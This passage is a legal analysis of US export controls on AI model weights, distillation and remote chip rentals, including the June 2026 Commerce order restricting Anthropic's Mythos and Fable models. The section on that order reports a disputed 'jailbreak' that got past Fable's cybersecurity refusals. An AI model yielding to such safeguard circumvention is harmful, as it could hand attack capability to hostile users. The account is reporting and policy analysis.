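BIS designed this calculation for goods like aircraft, where an exporter can list the American parts and look up their prices. BIS also applies it to software and technology, though an exporter must file a one-time report before relying on it for technology. The calculation is hard to apply to fine-tuned weights, because fine-tuning can change every number in the file, usually by very little. The file would be almost wholly foreign if the exporter counted how many numbers changed, but almost wholly American if the exporter measured how much they changed.

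The regulation uses market value rather than either of these measures. Suppose a company abroad receives American weights worth $40 million, fine-tunes them and can sell the result for $50 million. The American share is 80 percent. If better data raised the price of the result to $200 million, the share would be 20 percent, below the usual 25 percent limit, even though fine-tuning might have changed the weights no more than in the first case. Many developers have no market price to use because they sell access to a closed model rather than copies of it.

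The popular technique of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the problem easier to see. Instead of changing a layer's table of weights W directly, a developer trains two much smaller tables, B and A, and uses

W′ = W + BA.

For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, W has 100 million numbers. If B and A are each 16 numbers wide on their short side, they have 320,000 numbers together, about 0.3% as many. A developer can keep B and A in a separate file, called an adapter, that contains none of the American numbers and is useless without them. Sending only the adapter to a customer who already has the American model is quite different from merging it into that model and sending the result, though the customer ends up with the same model.

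These difficulties seldom matter under the present law, because only *controlled* American content counts, meaning content that would need a license if sent by itself to the same country. With 4E091 gone, most American weights probably need no license for most destinations, so the controlled share is zero regardless of the file's value. The share could be above zero for embargoed destinations such as North Korea, where even EAR99 items generally need a license.

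The 2025 rule would have made American weights controlled content almost everywhere. BIS left the *de minimis* section unchanged and relied on the new direct product rule instead. That was sensible, because finding out which chips a company used is much easier than pricing the American part of a fine-tuned file. In November 2026 BIS took a more direct approach for chips by applying its new data-centre control to covered American-origin items even after someone builds them into a foreign product. It could do the same for weights if it ever controls them again.

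### Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

An item's American share matters only if the item is foreign. An American model that a company fine-tunes abroad is probably still American, because the company has only modified it, as a factory might modify an imported machine, and most of its ability still comes from the original training. An American item stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes, regardless of its American share. After a very long second training run, it becomes more reasonable to treat the model as foreign, but the EAR don't specify how much training is enough.

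Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually ones with the same architecture and a common ancestor. The simplest method takes an average:

W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂.

With α at one half, each parent contributes half of every number. The regulation would again measure the American share by value, so a model with one American parent would not necessarily count as 50 percent American. If the parents are a private American model and a published Chinese one, publication of the Chinese parent does not release the American contribution from control. The merged file arguably mixes American and foreign technology, which the rules on American content address.

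The 2025 rule did not mention merging, though its note on "other techniques" for modifying a model probably covered it. Counting a merged model's training operations would have been harder. If a base model needed 9 × 10²⁵ operations and two versions of it each needed 3 × 10²⁴ more, counting the base once gives 9.6 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. Adding the full totals of both versions gives 1.86 × 10²⁶, well above it. The first method is better because BIS said in a technical note on data from other models that nobody should count the same training operation twice.

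A model trained by distillation (the student) need not contain any of the old model's weights. BIS addressed this in 2025 by changing how developers count training operations. If more than ten percent of the student's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. If several models with unpublished weights supplied the data, only the largest of their training runs counted.

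Suppose a developer trains a student with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and spends a fifth of them on unpublished answers from a closed American model. That model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and 10²⁴ to generate the answers. The total becomes

5 × 10²⁵ + 10²⁴ + 3 × 10²⁶ = 3.51 × 10²⁶.

The student's total is now over the 10²⁶ threshold, although its own training used only half that much compute. If the American model had been published, the total would have been 5.1 × 10²⁵. If the answers had made up only eight percent of the training, or someone had already published them, the developer would have added nothing to the student's own training compute.

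This count alone would not have brought the student model under US controls. For weights trained abroad, the direct product rule still required controlled chips, so a student trained entirely on other chips would have stayed outside the rule however much it had learned from the American model. BIS would also have struggled to check the records behind the count, since data from an API carries no reliable mark once it is in a training set.

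Today distillation alone almost certainly does not bring a student model under the EAR. Its developer never receives the American weights, and ordinary answers about history or programming are not controlled technology. The section on *de minimis* does refer to foreign technology "drawn from" American technology, which describes distillation fairly well, but it too concerns controlled technology, which the answers mostly are not. American officials have accused Chinese firms of distilling models against their owners' terms. Doing so may breach a contract, but that does not bring the student under the EAR.

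BIS could write a broader rule. It already controls some foreign items "developed or produced from" certain American encryption products. Similar wording for AI would fit fine-tuned models well and might reach distilled ones. BIS would then have to decide how many answers from American models a training set can contain before the rule applies, which is harder now that such answers are widespread on the public internet.

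### The four cases under the 2025 rule and today

The French company in Case A trained a private model with 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips. Under the 2025 rule, its weights would have been subject to the EAR unless a published model had raised M above that figure. The company would have needed no license to run the model on its own servers in France. It could have sent the weights to a German manufacturer under the exception, given adequate security, but an application to send them to a Brazilian bank would have faced a presumption of denial. Under today's law, the weights are generally outside the EAR, and the company may send them to the bank without asking BIS. The main risk is a recipient with footnote 1 or footnote 4 status. French and European export law still applies.

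In Case B the Chinese company trained in Malaysia before publishing. If the model was above the 2025 threshold, the unpublished weights on the Malaysian servers would have been subject to the EAR, and copying them to Beijing would have required a license that BIS would presumably have refused. Posting them publicly from Malaysia would probably have required no license, so the rule could not have stopped the release. The data-centre operator would also have had reason for caution, because BIS warned providers of computing power that they might be aiding a violation if they trained a covered model for such a customer and let it leave without a license. Today training on Nvidia chips does not by itself make the weights subject to the EAR, even before release. Whether the operator could lawfully supply the chips or the computing power is a separate question.

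In Case C, the 2025 rule could have applied through Huawei's chips. In May 2025 guidance, BIS said that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips were probably subject to the EAR because someone had likely designed them with American software or made them on American-derived equipment. A cluster of these chips could have counted as a plant under the 2025 rule, in which case a large enough model would have been subject to the EAR until the developer published it. Any private version the developer kept back would also have been subject to the EAR. BIS would have struggled to detect a transfer inside China. Under current law, neither the Huawei chips nor the Chinese developer brings the weights under the EAR. If the developer gave a private version to Huawei's cloud division to host, the footnote 1 rule might apply, but only if BIS persuaded a court that a data centre is a plant.

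The Emirati company in Case D was outside the 18 partners in 2025. If the American model was above the threshold, the developer would have needed a license to send it, and the company would have needed another to pass its fine-tuned version to a hospital in Saudi Arabia. If the company had fine-tuned the model on Nvidia chips, the direct product rule would have covered the result even if it counted as a new foreign product. If the company had used chips outside the list, BIS would have had to rely on the file's American origin or content.

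Today Case D is the only one of the four in which the weights are probably subject to the EAR, because they started as an American item and fine-tuning most likely did not change that. The company can still send them to the Saudi hospital without a license if the weights are EAR99 and no order from the Commerce Department covers the original model. It would need a license to send them to a company on the Entity List.

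## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department has imposed a license requirement on particular AI models only once. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could receive Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The requirement lasted 18 days and concerned American weights that Anthropic kept private. It still matters for weights made abroad, because Commerce treated the use of a model over the internet as an export of the model.

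### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had launched the two models on 9 June, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards that made it refuse many cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic removed some of those safeguards from Mythos and released it to selected organisations.

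Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave Anthropic roughly 90 minutes to comply. The letter, as printed in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required an "individually-validated license" for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models. The requirement also covered releasing them to foreign people inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

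Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, but gave no technical details. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

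Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. In the company's account, the government gave only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities.

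Both accounts could describe the same demonstration, because a trick that exposes minor flaws in one codebase might expose serious ones in another. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. But the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the weakness was.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption covered organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable remained subject to the order.

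Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The company had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, so the government still claimed the power to impose it.

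### The two legal grounds

Several sections of the EAR let BIS send is-informed letters. These letters are usually private and take effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to invite comments first. In August 2022 BIS used one to stop Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a license, about six weeks before it published a rule for the whole industry. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that such letters often come before broader public restrictions.

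Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is section 1758 of ECRA, cited in the letter as 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1). It requires the Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies, and expressly allows "interim controls", such as notifying a person "that a license is required" (text at FindLaw). That wording describes an is-informed letter almost exactly, and is the government's best support.

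But the provision covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which calls for an interagency process with a public comment period. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). BIS listed AI in November 2018 among the fields it was considering, but it was asking for help in deciding which technologies to identify. Commerce could reply that an interim control is useless if it has to wait for public comment. That is a fair policy argument, but the statute still requires the technology to be "identified".

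The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, needs no such process. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the agency require a license for "specific exports", and for specific reexports and in-country transfers, if the item is subject to the EAR and there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. The section names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers two further groups of countries, which include Iran and North Korea. A company that knows its item is going to a military-intelligence user covered by the section needs a license even if the agency has not sent it a letter.

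### Whether a model is an item under the EAR

Anthropic is an American company with unpublished weights, so the connection to the United States was clear. It is unclear how the EAR classify a model. Mayer Brown notes that the January 2025 rule controlled weights, whereas the letter named the models themselves. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and the letter did not identify the item.

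Weights fit the definition best, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". But a license requirement for the weights alone would have affected few people, mainly foreign employees who can open the file, because Anthropic's customers never receive it. Whether the requirement applied even to those employees would depend on how weights are classified. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, so if weights are more like a compiled program than like technical knowledge, showing them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco is not an export.

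Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could also have used the exclusion for published software. That seems unlikely to have worked, because the exclusion in section 734.7 depends on whether people can freely obtain and share the software. Hundreds of millions of people could question the model, but none of them could obtain a copy or pass one on.

### Whether remote use is an export

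For most users the order depended on this premise, and BIS's own earlier advice was against it. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised a company that renting out computing power over the internet is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. That opinion concerned customers who ran their own programs on the provider's machines, which is quite different from a company answering questions with its own model.

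In a second opinion, issued in January 2011, BIS decided that a cloud provider needs no deemed-export license for foreign administrators who maintain its systems, because the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) points out that BIS did not address releases to any other foreign national. The opinion gives little help to an AI developer whose foreign engineers work directly on its own weights.

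The third opinion is the closest to Fable's case. A company asked about a "cloud-based storefront", where users run an application on the seller's server with all its features and never download it. This is a fair description of Fable if "model" replaces "application". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that "there is no export of software", even when the software was restricted encryption and the user was a foreign government.

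The 2014 opinion also has a qualification that helps the government: there "may be export of technology in this context". Rozenshtein develops a similar idea. If Fable gave a user in another country instructions for building a controlled cyber tool, those instructions might be controlled technology, and they would certainly have left the United States. The control list covers tools that command or deliver "intrusion software", but it excludes disclosing vulnerabilities so that someone can fix them. A theory based on the model's outputs would need to distinguish attack instructions from the sort of bug-fixing that Anthropic described.

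The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's order named the models, not a class of answers, and that nobody can release an answer that does not exist yet. It also cites BIS's 2016 statement that "potential access" to technology is not a release. Commerce might answer that a competitor can distill the model from enough of its replies, but the EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule even though programmers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. The objection looks right under the current text. Some answers may be exports, but that does not by itself support a worldwide ban on asking the models questions.

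These opinions do not bind BIS permanently. Each rests on the facts one company presented, and an agency can change its position if it explains why. BIS gave no explanation in June, and the first two opinions were still on its website in May.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would extend export controls to remote access by letting BIS require a license when a foreign person uses an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and in August it was still with the Senate Banking Committee. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

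Mayer Brown reads the bill as a judgment by legislators that BIS lacks this power. Courts are wary of such inferences, because Congress also legislates to settle doubts, and a vote by one chamber does not change the law. Still, it would be odd for 369 members to vote for a power they thought the department already had. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing power would not do the bill's job, because it covers advanced chips rather than access to models.

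### Whether a military-intelligence rule can cover everyone

The "end users" in Section 744.22 are the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces of the countries it names, such as Russia's GRU. Commerce used the section to require a license for people outside those organisations, such as a nurse in Toronto or Anthropic's own British engineers.

Some of that reach can reasonably be defended. The section covers the risk of "diversion" as well as direct sales, and it applies to some of these organisations wherever they are. A GRU officer could open an account with a Canadian address, and a company that cannot verify nationality cannot easily exclude him. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis.

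However, BIS may use the section only for "specific exports", and an order covering every transfer to every foreigner is hardly specific. Any popular online product carries the risk that one customer in a million is an impostor, so on this reading a rule about military intelligence would become a general licensing power. The review policy also fits badly, because applications under section 744.22 face a presumption of denial, which makes sense for the GRU but not for a hospital in Leeds. Lutnick's exemptions suggest that Commerce could have identified a narrower set of risky users, given time.

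### The government's defence and the lawsuit

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. Kessler said that is-informed letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that license applications get. That doesn't settle whether Commerce had to identify the technology first under section 1758, and S&P Global's account includes no argument from Kessler that remote use is an export. Asked what would happen if the next developer did not cooperate, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

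Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. On 23 June it sued in the federal district court in Washington, asking the judge to vacate the order and forbid its enforcement. Legion argues that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest" (quoted in Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). It also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great importance. It makes sense for Legion to argue that Commerce had no power at all, because ECRA shields BIS's ordinary decisions from the usual judicial review.

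No ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* is publicly known. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, so the government can argue that there is no longer an order to vacate. Courts sometimes continue with such a case when the defendant could easily resume what it was doing, and it helps Legion that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement. If the judge dismisses the case as moot, the legal theory will remain untested until Commerce uses it again.

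### Letters to foreign developers and hosts

Section 744.22(b) does not limit these letters to American companies. It allows BIS to inform "you", and the rules on reexports and in-country transfers apply to both foreign and American firms. BIS could write to a developer in Paris or a data-centre operator in Kuala Lumpur, or inform a whole industry through a notice in the Federal Register.

But a letter can only add a license requirement to an item that is already subject to the EAR. Weights made abroad would first need a connection to the United States through their location, origin, content or production. The French company's private model in Case A has generally had no such connection since the weights rule ended. The Chinese models in Cases B and C are outside the EAR once their developers publish them, even if the government calls them dangerous in a letter.

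The Emirati company in Case D is the exception, because it holds a fine-tuned American model that probably remains an American item. If BIS found an unacceptable risk of diversion to one of the listed intelligence services, it could require the company to get a license before sending the weights to the Saudi hospital. If the company instead kept the weights in Abu Dhabi and let the hospital use the model online, each session would be a reexport under the June theory, but under the 2014 opinion the company would be sending no software to Saudi Arabia. A letter addressed only to the American developer would not impose a license requirement on the Emirati company's own transfers, so BIS would have to inform that company too.

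If the French company puts a copy of its model on a server in Virginia, that copy is subject to the EAR while it is there, and BIS could send a letter to the company or its American host. The original would be unaffected, and the company could still serve its foreign customers from France.

Kimi K3's weights are published, so a foreign user who reaches the model through an American host is not using a controlled model. But if BIS adopted the theory that a model's answers can be controlled technology, a new answer produced in Virginia would originate in the United States, and publication of the weights would not exempt it. The American host might then need a license to send certain answers abroad, while a host in Singapore running the same weights would not.

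Mayer Brown proposes the more regular method of publishing a control under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that the control list does not yet cover. BIS used this category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. Such an entry would give every developer the same technical threshold. It would also make the American part of a foreign model count as controlled content under the *de minimis* rule, at least for destinations where the entry required a license. It would not cover a model with no American part unless BIS also wrote a new direct product rule.

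The House members had asked Lutnick whether models that remained unrestricted, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Thomas and colleagues that there was "still a question mark" over how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models in the American market.

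## Reaching foreign training runs through the chips

Chinese companies that could not legally import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. On 19 November 2026 BIS imposed a license requirement on large rentals of this kind. The new section 744.24 of the EAR applies to the chips and the data centre but puts no condition on the resulting weights. It can therefore stop a developer from training a model only by denying it enough computing power beforehand.

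The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS still issued the rule under its own powers, so who wrote it probably makes no legal difference.

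### Who needs a license

A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to, or for, a company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. A subsidiary based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The rule covers servers and related software as well as chips. It applies to data centres in any foreign country, but delivering a chip to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, so the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting computing there.

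The company supplying the chips or computing power must apply for the license, not the Chinese customer. At first that is whoever ships the chips, such as a server maker in Taiwan. After delivery it is the data centre's owner or operator, because a change of use or user counts as an in-country transfer. Suppose an operator in the Malaysian state of Johor buys 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to serve a local bank, and six months later rents them to a laboratory in Beijing. Although the chips have not moved, the operator has transferred them and needs a license. Morrison Foerster says the requirement applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale. BIS could therefore regulate rentals without withdrawing its 2009 opinion that renting out computing power is not subject to the EAR.

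*Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. The definition also covers people who deliberately avoid finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. A distributor that sold 2,000 chips to an unknown Malaysian firm without asking whom it served would struggle to claim that it didn't know. If the customer had deceived the distributor with forged contracts, the distributor might have a defence, but the customer would not.

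The headquarters test dates from November 2023, when BIS began to require a license for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) recounts that companies later wondered whether this requirement had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2026 BIS told them that the requirement still applied. Section 744.24 extends the test from the company that receives the chips to the data centre's customers. A Singapore subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou meets the test, but a company with its real headquarters and its parent in Singapore does not, even if Chinese investors hold a minority of its shares. The rule covers indirect access, so customers can't avoid it by renting through a middleman.

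The requirement starts above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power. This is an aggregate figure, so it appears to count Chinese customers together, and so two with 400 H100s each would exceed it. The rule also adds up linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by spreading 3,000 H100s over four connected buildings. It is less clear whether the rule adds up sites that only the customer connects. A developer could rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators, who might not know about one another, and use a training method in which the sites work separately and occasionally exchange updates.

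An operator also can't avoid the rule by buying American-origin chips inside a larger foreign product, such as a prefabricated data centre from Japan, because section 744.24 allows no *de minimis* exemption.

BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what each person sees. Under it, a Chinese video app could rent 5,000 chips in Thailand to rank clips. The exception is hard to police because the same chips can train a language model, and cloud providers do not usually inspect what their customers run. If a customer switched from ranking clips to training a model, the operator would need a license but might never notice the switch.

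BIS will decide applications case by case, so it could approve a Chinese carmaker's crash simulations and refuse an AI laboratory. Its policy is stricter for Chinese-headquartered companies that want to own such chips outside China. The January notice in the Federal Register (2026) kept a presumption of denial for those companies.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This is a weaker threat than an outright ban, perhaps because continuing the same service on the same chips involves no new export or transfer. An operator that never wanted another American chip could take the risk, but few large operators are in that position, since they need replacement parts and want each new generation of chips.

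### Five countries with a wider requirement

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This requirement has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold and applies whether or not the customer is Chinese. A Malaysian university that orders 16 chips for its own researchers needs a license unless an exception applies.

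The country requirement does not apply to companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Johor with chips without a license, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. If the American company then rents computing power above the threshold to a Chinese laboratory, section 744.24 still applies.

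The country requirement makes up for a weakness in the end-use rule, section 744.24, which leaves sellers to judge whether they know enough to need a license. In the five listed countries, BIS can examine most sales to non-American buyers before they happen. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, and BIS has threatened further measures against governments that tolerate evasion.

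### What the threshold allows

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

and the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, gives similar figures of about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

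The 10²⁶ operations at which the Bureau of Industry and Security set its 2025 control on weights are a useful yardstick. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so a developer might get 40 percent of their top speed. On that assumption 760 H100s perform

760 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

They would need about 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or ten and a half years, to reach 10²⁶. A developer that wanted to finish in 90 days, which is 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, would need

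10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 32,000 chips.

That is more than forty times the threshold. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles an H100's speed without changing its TPP, but the smaller cluster would still take about five years.

BIS therefore set the limit far below the size of a frontier training run. One reason for a low limit is that a higher one would be easy to get around. If it were 32,000 chips, a developer could rent 10,000 and train for most of a year. Another is that much of the work on a model happens outside the main training run. The fine-tuning run of 3 × 10²¹ operations described earlier would take 760 H100s less than three hours. BIS says it wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them, and a Chinese company that serves customers from a data centre abroad uses up the same allowance as it would by training.

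The line also covers business that has little to do with advanced AI, such as a Chinese bank or game studio that rents 800 chips in Frankfurt. Developers can still train serious models while staying under it. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At that rate, 760 chips would complete the training in about five months. V3 was one of the best published models at the time, though it is far behind today's.

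BIS chose to measure capacity, whereas the 2025 rule counted operations. A customer with 10,000 chips for one day exceeds the threshold, while a customer with 700 chips for ten years does not, even though the second gets about 255 times as much computing. This makes sense for a rule that data centres have to apply, because an operator knows how many chips it has promised a customer but may not know what the customer does with them.

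### Whether earlier rentals were already unlawful

The government maintains that some earlier rentals to Chinese companies already broke the rules. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's assertions about these deployments "contestable". The dispute matters to operators because the government generally has five years to bring a case.

Most writers describing the rule assume that renting the chips was lawful before it. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, says the rule closes a "loophole". The same report covers Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling remote access to Chinese customers. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley concludes that, because BIS reaffirmed its 2009 opinion in 2014, American export controls did not bar data centres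 from serving customers who could not lawfully receive the chips themselves.

BIS's best reply is that those opinions concerned the service, while the older license requirement concerned the delivery of the chips. Since November 2023 a company has needed a license to send advanced chips to many third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. If a data centre ordered 10,000 chips because one Chinese company had agreed to rent them all for three years, it would be natural to say the chips were for that company. BIS also gave some warning in a May 2025 policy statement, which Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes as cautioning that "catch all" controls might cover chips for cloud providers that train models on behalf of Chinese-headquartered parties. But those controls concern specific dangerous uses, such as weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so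 the statement was not a general ban on renting.

The older text gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) only limited help. Its published example of a covered company is a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located abroad, which would hold the chips itself. It does not mention a Malaysian provider with a Chinese customer. In May, BIS told bona fide data-centre operators in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it was not requiring them to stop using their chips. In November, BIS described section 744.24 as "adding" an end-use control, which it would hardly have needed if the old one had covered rentals in general. The government has a fair case against an operator that bought a whole cluster for one Chinese tenant, but its case against an ordinary cloud provider that rented out spare capacity by the hour looks weak.

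### The guidance on Huawei's chips

BIS tries to limit who gets Nvidia's chips and to discourage everyone from using Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that using an Ascend chip "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. The Japan Times reported that the department later changed its statement to a warning about "the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, and that China's government accused the Trump administration of undermining the trade talks in Geneva.

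BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), the legal document behind the announcement, made a more careful claim. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, store, finance or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. If American software or equipment makes advanced Chinese chips subject to the EAR, as BIS presumes, the designer probably needed a license to send the design files to the factory, and the factory needed another to return the finished chips. Without those licenses, the chips result from a violation. By publishing this reasoning, BIS also gave its readers the "knowledge" that the prohibition requires.

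The presumption covers the three Ascend models named in the guidance and any other chip of that class from a company headquartered in China. BIS promised not to pursue anyone who obtains such a chip only to test what it can do.

BIS had used this method before. After the invasion of Ukraine, it published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent violation of the EAR, so that anyone who refuelled or repaired one risked a penalty. Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, sees the Ascend guidance as following the same logic. The aircraft list rested on firmer facts, because BIS could identify the plane and the flight. In the Ascend guidance, BIS presumes a violation for a whole class of chips whose manufacture the buyer never saw. If Huawei someday makes a chip without the relevant American software or equipment, the presumption will be wrong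 for that chip, but the buyer will have no easy way to prove it.

Lichtenbaum reports that in later meetings with industry groups, BIS officials read the prohibition still more broadly and would apply it to a company that supplies a part for somebody else's Ascend server or updates software supporting the chip. He finds the legal basis unclear, because a parts supplier arguably does not use or service the chip itself. The guidance will probably most affect foreign companies that also need American technology. A Saudi data centre that hopes to buy Nvidia chips next year has a good reason to avoid Huawei's, while a Chinese laboratory that can't buy Nvidia's chips has little to lose by using Huawei's.

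### Early signs of an effect

A week after the November rule took effect, Reuters reported on its likely consequences in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), carried by The Business Times. People familiar with Moonshot's plans said the gap between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power overseas. On that assumption, Cornelißen estimates that the next one, Kimi K4, would come out in mid-2027. Cornelißen also cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

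Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, which one of the sources attributed partly to American companies' better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the source said the new limits could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

It is too early to call any of this an effect of the rule. Z.ai was already late before the rule. Moonshot's estimate assumes it would lose all overseas computing, but under the BIS rule developers can still rent below the threshold and data centres can apply for licenses. All of this information comes from anonymous insiders, who may have reasons to overstate or understate the damage. But if Kimi K3 did depend on rented Nvidia chips, as The Information reported, a delay to its successor is plausible,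 though even the gloomier forecast is for a delay of about six months.

Developers can also make up some of the loss with better methods. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times that size. The rule may affect data centres sooner than developers. The Business Times reports that operators in Asia have been sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. That 7 percent fall is consistent with the loss of Chinese customers, though rental prices move for other reasons too.

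### Weights from an unlawful training run

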